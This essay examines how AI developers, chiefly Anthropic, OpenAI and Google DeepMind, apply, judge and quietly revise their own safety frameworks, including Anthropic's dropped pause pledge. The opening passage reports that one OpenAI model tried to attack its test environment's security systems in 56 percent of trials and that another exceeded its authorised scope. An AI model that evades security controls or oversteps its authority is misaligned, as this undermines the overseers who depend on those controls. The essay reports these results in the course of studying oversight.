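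To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but cannot rule out rare failures. For instance, even 100 independent tests without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3 percent. A model may also behave differently in a simulation than in ordinary use.

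The framework requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI could only discover Astra's abilities by testing a model it had already partly trained. If Astra crossed the threshold some weeks before the August tests, OpenAI may have been developing a Critical model under safeguards meant for a lower level. It would then have unknowingly broken the framework's terms, and the stronger controls it added afterwards would not change that.

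OpenAI's next decision was the opposite. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

If GPT-6.1 Astra is also at the Critical level, this looks like a clear case of a developer failing its own standard. OpenAI held the model back because of the failure, which is consistent with a promise not to release a model until its safeguards are adequate. The decision shows that a company can apply such a standard against itself even close to a release date. But shelving a public release does not by itself prevent internal use, where an agent that exceeds its authority can also do damage.

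### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic faced a harder question because its threshold covers the speed of AI progress as well as what a model can do. So far, the dispute has been about the speed of progress.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to compare the current or expected rate of progress with two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

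Using both baselines makes a large difference. In the policy's example, baseline progress is 9-fold a year, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Suppose research has become harder, and the yearly gain would have fallen to 3-fold without AI but stays at 9-fold with it. Anthropic then achieves in one year what would have taken two years without AI (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. But 9-fold is only the old rate, far short of 81-fold, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

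Anthropic settled this case explicitly in July 2026. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same rate.

That is a sensible reason if the danger is runaway acceleration. However, the company in this example depends on AI for half of its progress, measured in years of work saved, and a thief who stole its models might gain a similar advantage. Anthropic's policy does not ignore such dependence, since the company separately assesses the risk that its models will sabotage important work. But its promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

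### How close the finding was

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

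In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter much. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. The July revision doesn't explain their disagreement with those who thought it had, because the dispute was about an overall acceleration, which also counts under the revised text.

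In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and found no sustained doubling. But Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card, a safety document published with the model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the estimate does not rule out a doubling.

By then, four METR researchers were already conducting an 11-week study that drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reproduces the main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the policy's example, that interval corresponds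 to a gain of between 27-fold and 470-fold a year, a range that includes the 81-fold threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic would have crossed a threshold based on those estimates long ago. It chose to measure the resulting progress, which is more relevant to the danger but takes longer to show up.

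In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

This sequence supports part of the case for self-judgement. Anthropic reached an unwelcome conclusion using information that nobody else could fully see. But it also admitted that it had recognised an acceleration too late. Even an honest company can make that mistake, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them.

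Counting expected progress lets Anthropic act before test results arrive, but outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a test score. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions, so readers know what Anthropic decided but have little of the evidence for it.

The effect of the November finding is also unclear. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The filing that announced the finding said the company was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November Amodei announced several precautions, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises in a hostile account of his essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it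 became better at detecting misuse. It had also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei would extend the delay to the next model's training if he was not satisfied with progress by January. These steps are substantial, but Anthropic chose them after the finding and had not promised them in its policy.

### Review that starts after the verdict

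Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold. Outside review would be most useful when Anthropic concludes that a model does not cross the threshold, because that conclusion spares it further duties.

If Anthropic estimated that a model was just below the threshold and removed all the evidence for that estimate from the public report, the policy would not require an outside review. If the estimate were wrong, Anthropic would not have to get the review that might have found the error.

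There are some ways around this problem. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version. Anthropic can also invite reviewers when it doesn't have to, as it did in August without having concluded that it had crossed the threshold. METR's calculation of 1.97 came from that invitation. Without it, the public would have known only that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than 2.

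The November finding may not make review compulsory either, because it is based on future models. If the next Risk Report covers only models like Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could argue that none of them is highly capable.

The reviews so far suggest that outsiders can improve a company's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though METR could still have thought the risk was low. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change its public report accordingly.

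The company still controls much of what reviewers can do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its November study, METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

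Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker reason to let the company choose which evidence stays secret, since it has an interest in the result.

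Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that it can be candid, but that doesn't help if a company stops inviting reviewers. For now, reviewers' access depends on company policy, even where Anthropic has promised to let some of them work on its premises.

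### Whether doubt is enough

OpenAI began to act on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security for the model's weights.

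The policy in force was Version 2.2, effective 14 May. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each dangerous capability. For Opus 4, it could no longer make that case about biological weapons as clearly as it had for earlier models. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it described the new protections as a precaution. If the policy had required stronger safeguards only after proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with the older ones while it kept testing.

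The current automated-research threshold reverses the burden. It is met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds, so it is not met while Anthropic remains undecided. Some parts of the test are easier to satisfy, since the company only has to find it *plausible* that automation caused much of the doubling. But it must first conclude that progress has doubled or will double.

METR considered a crossing plausible for the July models. That was not enough for the rule to apply as written, but it probably would have been if the rule had applied unless Anthropic could rule out a crossing.

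A developer and the public may want different rules for when extra safeguards are required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost 1 and that releasing a dangerous model without them does 20 worth of harm. For society as a whole, the safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 percent, because 5 percent of 20 is 1. Now suppose the developer pays the whole cost of the safeguards but suffers only a tenth of the harm, which is 2. The safeguards are then worth it to the developer only if the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent. A developer that follows its own interest will therefore want evidence that danger is more likely than not, even when the public would be better off if it acted on a much smaller chance.

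The burden of proof also affects how carefully a developer tests. A developer that must add safeguards unless it can rule out danger has a reason to test well, because poor tests leave it with costly safeguards it may not need. If it must add them only once danger is proven, poor tests help it avoid them.

A strict rule triggered by doubt could apply to almost every new model, because tests for dangerous capabilities rarely give certainty. Customers would then lose useful services, and the company would come under pressure to weaken the safeguards or the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. He would prefer them to honour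 their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

The developer also decides how much doubt about a threshold calls for stronger protections. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the automated-research threshold, while conceding that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would have liked. A similar difficulty with Opus 4 had led it to apply the stronger protections. With Opus 4.6 it kept to its finding, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

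Both responses may have been reasonable, since the evidence and the risks were different. But Anthropic had not stated in advance how low the probability of danger had to be before it would consider the danger ruled out. Without that figure, neither critics nor the company can show whether it treated the same amount of doubt consistently.

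## Changing the commitment after falling short

A developer that expects to fail its own standard, or has already failed it, can rewrite the standard. Seven of the twelve developers with safety frameworks have issued more than one version, and many of their changes were probably improvements or routine maintenance. But some may have released a developer from a commitment it was about to break, and outsiders can find it hard to tell those changes from the others.

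### Who can change the text

Anthropic has used much the same amendment procedure since 2023. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In Version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to publish the new text before any change took effect, but the current version lets it publish on the day the change takes effect.

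An Anthropic spokesperson has denied that the company can update the policy at any time, citing this process. The process does prevent one executive from rewriting the policy alone. But it includes no waiting period or public comment, and Version 2.2 did not require the company to give a reason for a change. California now requires large developers to justify material changes.

Under Version 2.2, the two executives who proposed changes also decided whether safeguards were adequate. If a safeguard fell short, they could record the failure or ask the board to stop requiring that safeguard.

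The trustees have less power over amendments than over some individual decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk needs their approval. But the board could remove that requirement by amendment after only consulting them. The trustees' main influence over amendments probably comes from choosing some of the directors.

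Version 2.2 also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own models would then add little further risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

A company can avoid the amendment procedure by keeping details out of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, explaining that the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This may well have improved testing, but it also let Anthropic make a test easier without amending the policy.

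### Whether an amendment can cure a failure

A developer that expects to miss a 1 March deadline for securing its model weights can follow its own procedure for amending the policy in February and move the deadline to June. It then breaks no promise on 1 March, because it no longer has to be ready by that date. If it amends the policy only after missing the deadline, the amendment ends the breach, but the developer was still in breach from the deadline until the amendment.

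Some of the duties in Version 2.2 concerned past conduct. Anthropic had to investigate possible violations, take corrective action on those it confirmed, and document what it did. About once a year, it also had to commission an outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer in December would have to judge events in early March by the text in force at the time of those events.

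An amendment can still remove most of the practical consequences of a failure. A fallback duty, such as pausing training until the weights are secure, usually disappears along with the standard it depends on. The developer has a breach on its record but can resume training.

Clarifications are harder to judge because they can legitimately apply to past conduct. A true clarification states what the text already meant, so conduct that complies with the new wording also complied with the old. This gives a developer that has fallen short a reason to call its amendment a clarification. Under Version 2.2, if the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clear up the ambiguity in the next version. One check on such a clarification is whether an ordinary reader could have read the old text that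 way before anyone had an interest in doing so.

Admitting the change openly doesn't undo the failure either. thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance, with Version 3.0, that it would not keep some of its promises, but argues that it must still face the consequences of breaking promises people had relied on. That seems right when someone had already acted on the old text, such as an engineer who turned down other jobs because of it.

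### What developers change and what they disclose

For *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, including nine that they had replaced without assigning a new version number. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, the strength of the obligation (which could range from "may" to "must"), what the developer had to disclose, or what followed from a test result.

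Zhu classed a material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its general type but not the direction or content of the change. For example, Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but its changelog lists only "adjusting the update cadence". A change was silent if the developer published an account that did not identify it even in general terms. In 2025 OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this.

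Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened, such as Google DeepMind's in April 2026, which strengthened ten and weakened six.

The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. With those included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes. The 75 percent figure is the relevant one for judging whether developers kept their old promises. Judging whether the frameworks became weaker overall would require knowing how much the new commitments are worth, which Zhu does not measure. Both figures also count every commitment equally, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as much as Meta's 2026 decision to let a high-risk model be deployed with mitigations, when its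 earlier framework had said not to release such a model.

Zhu also counted 54 commitments as weakened even though they became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without them, the share of weakenings is 70 percent, so this choice doesn't explain the result.

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account for them. Across the eight, 64 percent of material changes were silent if partly announced changes are counted as silent, and 30 percent if they are not.

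On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 percent and 30 percent. Developers were thus about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they were more often vague about the weakenings they mentioned than about the strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

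A marked-up copy of the old text avoids most of this vagueness. When Anthropic moved from Version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading. Anthropic has published such copies for its other revisions since May 2025, but not for Version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, and Anthropic's account did not identify 27 of them even in general terms. Version 2.2, then in force, had committed Anthropic to record "any differences from the prior draft". If Zhu's coding is right and "any" is taken literally, Anthropic broke its own amendment procedure in making this revision.

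The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, assisted with the first pass and did all the reliability checks. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules. The models mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it, and when two models coded a fresh sample, agreement on this question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient figure is especially fragile. It was 53 percent before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced. The strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

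The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that AI developers are less open about revisions than, say, banks or airlines. It does not trace Anthropic's revisions of March and May 2025, which are among the most disputed.

### The review that made the news in July 2026

*Here & Now*, a radio programme that NPR and WBUR produce together, reported that the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols" (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, WBUR, 2026). The report was based on the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

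The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous thresholds. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, keeping the individual ones confidential, and no company scored higher than C+.

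These grades are expert opinions, and a different panel might have given different ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights openly. The grades also depend partly on whether companies answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, though neither has much to do with whether they keep their commitments.

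These problems matter less for the finding about weakened pledges, because readers can check it against the frameworks. Meta's changelog records the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI's changelog lists the clause that lets it adjust safeguards when a competitor lacks them, and Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause. The Index is therefore right that these companies loosened their pledges. But "quietly" is the wrong word for these changes, though it fits some of the smaller ones that Zhu found.

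Meta offers a better example of a quiet change. In March 2025 it replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The framework had covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, but the new text covered only those that would exceed them.

### Telling learning from escape

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that they expected investors and suppliers of computing power to reject safety commitments that reduced returns. Developers usually explain changes by saying they have learned something since they wrote the original commitment. Both explanations can be true of the same amendment, but some evidence helps to distinguish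 them.

The timing of a change is the easiest thing to check. A developer that loosens a rule a year before any model is close to triggering it is probably not evading it, but loosening the rule a week before having to comply is suspicious. Timing can't justify more than suspicion, because honest corrections also tend to come shortly before a deadline. Engineers often discover that a requirement is pointless or badly worded when they first try to carry it out.

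The developer's stated reason for the change should still hold if it had already met the old standard. In October 2024 Anthropic extended, from three months to six, one of the intervals that triggered a full assessment of a model, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often at the expense of improving their tests. That would be a good reason even for a company that had never missed a deadline, unlike "we were not going to be ready". Some reasons are harder to classify. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, for example, an executive explains Version 3.0 by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

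The direction of the changes also matters, because learning should sometimes lead to stricter rules. A single loosened rule shows little, but a long run of them is harder to attribute to learning. Zhu's 75 percent is some evidence of escape, but it is also roughly what one would expect if the first frameworks had promised too much and the developers were correcting them.

The most informative test of a change is whether the old text would have blocked or delayed a release that the developer was about to make. If so, the developer benefited from the change, and its reason needs to be good enough to justify that particular release. Otherwise, there was little to escape. Usually only the developer knows whether the old text would have held up the release, and it could answer the question publicly by publishing how the new model would have fared under the old rules.

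### Anthropic's two revisions before Claude Opus 4

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic described AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. This would have kept it from building a model at one level before it knew what the next level required. Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, in Version 2.1 of the policy. About seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without having specified level 4 protections.

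Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not come in discrete levels, so defining the tests for a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate AI research, and it does not depend on whether Anthropic was ready for level 4. But it only explains why Anthropic stopped planning level by level. Anthropic could still have promised to define the next set of safeguards for each danger separately, which would have been a stronger commitment than promising to reconsider a list.

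It is unclear whether the old promise would have delayed Opus 4. By then Anthropic had defined two capabilities that it expected to require level 4 protections (helping state weapons programmes and dramatically accelerating AI progress), but it had left the protections to a future update. It could also have argued that it had not yet "reached" level 3, because it applied the level 3 protections only as a precaution. Dropping the promise meant it didn't have to make that argument. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog.

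The second revision, Version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is supposed to protect model weights from most thieves, including criminal groups and employees. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new text excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

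Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill, and included any employee who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to carry it out, though it still covered theft by employees without such access.

Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get access through a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, than through theft. In its view, the few employees who might be able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. At the corresponding threshold for automated research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

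These are claims about risk, so they would apply equally to a company that had already met the older standard. The claim about employees is weaker than it looks, because one thief who posted the weights online could give many people a model without safeguards.

The timing is also much worse than in March, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard a week before it applied. If Anthropic could not meet the standard, its policy called for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed too, it had to delete the weights, and it could not train comparable or stronger models until the standard was in place. Narrowing the standard made all of this less likely. Anthropic does not say in the changelog whether it could have met the older version. If it could have, the change looks like an ordinary correction made at a bad time. If it couldn't, the change let Anthropic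 release Opus 4 without first fixing the problem or adopting an equally strong substitute.

### The number DeepMind removed

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The threshold covered any model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 DeepMind removed the number and the years, so progress now had to accelerate substantially "from historical rates". It also removed "can", so a model that could speed up research does not reach the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

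The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI progressed by 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 21 in 2026. Progress in 2026 is 2.1 times as fast as the 2020–2024 rate, which exceeds the 2x example. But if "historical rates" includes 2025, a developer could compare 21 with 15 and report that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. Counting recent fast progress as historical raises the baseline and makes it harder to show that AI is accelerating.

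DeepMind explained that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. Zhu counts this as a partial announcement because it points readers to the right part of the framework but suggests the opposite of what happened to this threshold. DeepMind weakened 17 commitments in that revision and did not clearly announce any of those changes.

In DeepMind's defence, "e.g." marked 2x as an example and not a limit, and changes to examples are immaterial under Zhu's own rules. The case for a material weakening therefore depends more on the removal of the years and the word "can". AI progress is also hard to measure, but a rough figure was possible. At the time, Anthropic estimated normal progress at about 35-fold a year and set its own threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly 1,000-fold.

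Little here suggests that DeepMind escaped a particular duty by changing its wording, since Zhu reports no pending release that the old wording would have blocked. But the change makes it harder for anyone to check DeepMind's judgement later. Readers of METR's 2026 review could see how close Anthropic had come to its threshold because that threshold was a number. DeepMind's 2025 wording sets no number that an outsider could compare with an equally good measurement.

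## The dispute over Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. This is the best-known amendment to a safety framework. People who had trusted the promise and people who had warned against trusting it then argued about whether it had ever been a commitment.

### The old pledge and its replacement

Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, opened with a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under its procedure, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below that threshold. If it then could not show that its safeguards met the standard for that threshold, it had to restrict deployment and further training.

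If interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, did not prevent misuse, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If security fell short, it had to pause training any model at least as capable. Anthropic promised to prepare its staff for such pauses and to run exercises, though it thought the harshest restrictions would rarely be necessary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no general duty of this kind. The table compares what the two versions required of Anthropic, leaving out their clauses about competitors.

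| What the model can do | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make biological weapons | Have ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft, or restrict the model | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with no stated duty to pause |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Have ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No separate threshold |
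| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Have at least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Pursue security research, monitoring and alignment tests, and report on them, with no stated duty to pause |

The last row matters most. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 security in detail, but it had promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

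GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also, it says, lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

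The argument about rivals is a good reason for a pause pledge to have an exit clause, but Version 2.2 already had one for careless rivals. The argument does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the pledge before that clause applied.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

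Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard, the next one Anthropic faced, with RAND's SL4. Even if SL5 was impossible, Anthropic might still have been able to meet ASL-4.

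Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. This deserves some credit, because a company that only wanted to escape its obligations could have kept the pledge and set weak requirements, which would have attracted much less criticism.

### The case that the pledge never bound

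A pledge to pause matters most when a company can build a more dangerous model but cannot yet protect it. Until then, the company can keep the pledge without pausing. Critics say Anthropic withdrew its pledge just as it was approaching that point. They argue that a promise was never binding if the company will drop it whenever it becomes hard to keep.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against states in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He also thought Anthropic should not do either. So he expected Anthropic to fail the old standard and wanted it to continue anyway.

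Competition was not a new problem either. METR had discussed careless rivals when it proposed these policies in 2023, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not new.

On 10 November 2026, eight and a half months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old threshold was worded differently, so it is uncertain what Version 2.2 would have required then. But the old pledge might well have required a pause within a year of its removal.

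Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, complained that people need to be able to rely on commitments when conditions are bad, "not just when they're easy to make". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has ended its experiment in restricting itself. He wants its staff to describe their plans as intentions rather than commitments. He also expects Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse for almost any risk.

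Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. In November Anthropic postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. The delay is some evidence against him, but it may not be long or costly enough to meet his test.

The most direct testimony about how Anthropic's staff described the pledge comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka says employees also told him they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not.

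Even so, Habryka does not want Anthropic to pause because of the old policy, which he calls unworkable. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and says essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it once said it would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, says he never had any confidence in the policy. As far as he can recall, AI companies that promise expensive safety measures always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with a promised ethics board.

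Yudkowsky also says events proved him right to call the policy empty. One reader searched for an earlier written prediction and found none, though Habryka remembers Yudkowsky making such predictions aloud to a group in 2024. Whether he predicted it beforehand affects how much credit he deserves as a forecaster, but not whether the policy was empty.

The policy as a whole had some effect, so calling it "empty" is too strong. To comply with the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it has run them since May 2025. Karnofsky, who had no reason to overpraise the old policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy very much like it. Cohen's reply to Hobbes also shows that a promise can bind its maker until the maker withdraws it. The criticism is more convincing about the pause pledge, because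 Anthropic dropped it before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He began pushing for a new version the next month and takes significant responsibility for the result.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy. He also says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. But the warning was much narrower at first. According to GovAI, the 2023 version mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent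 safeguards. Karnofsky's description therefore fits the later text much better than the 2023 version, which made the pledge famous.

In 2026, Anthropic used its amendment power rather than that exit clause, and it did not claim that a rival had crossed a threshold with weaker safeguards.

Karnofsky accepts that keeping the old text until the exit clause applied would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans for reducing risk. He also feared that if Anthropic dropped its rules at the last moment, other developers would conclude that they could scrap their own as soon as it was inconvenient to keep them. Critics would say that developers can draw the same conclusion from what Anthropic did.

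Karnofsky also argues that the policy was valuable because it made Anthropic do safety work, and that this did not require an unbreakable promise. His main example is the effort to stop people using Claude to make chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. A public goal with the leadership's support made it harder for any of them to neglect the work, because missing the goal would embarrass the company.

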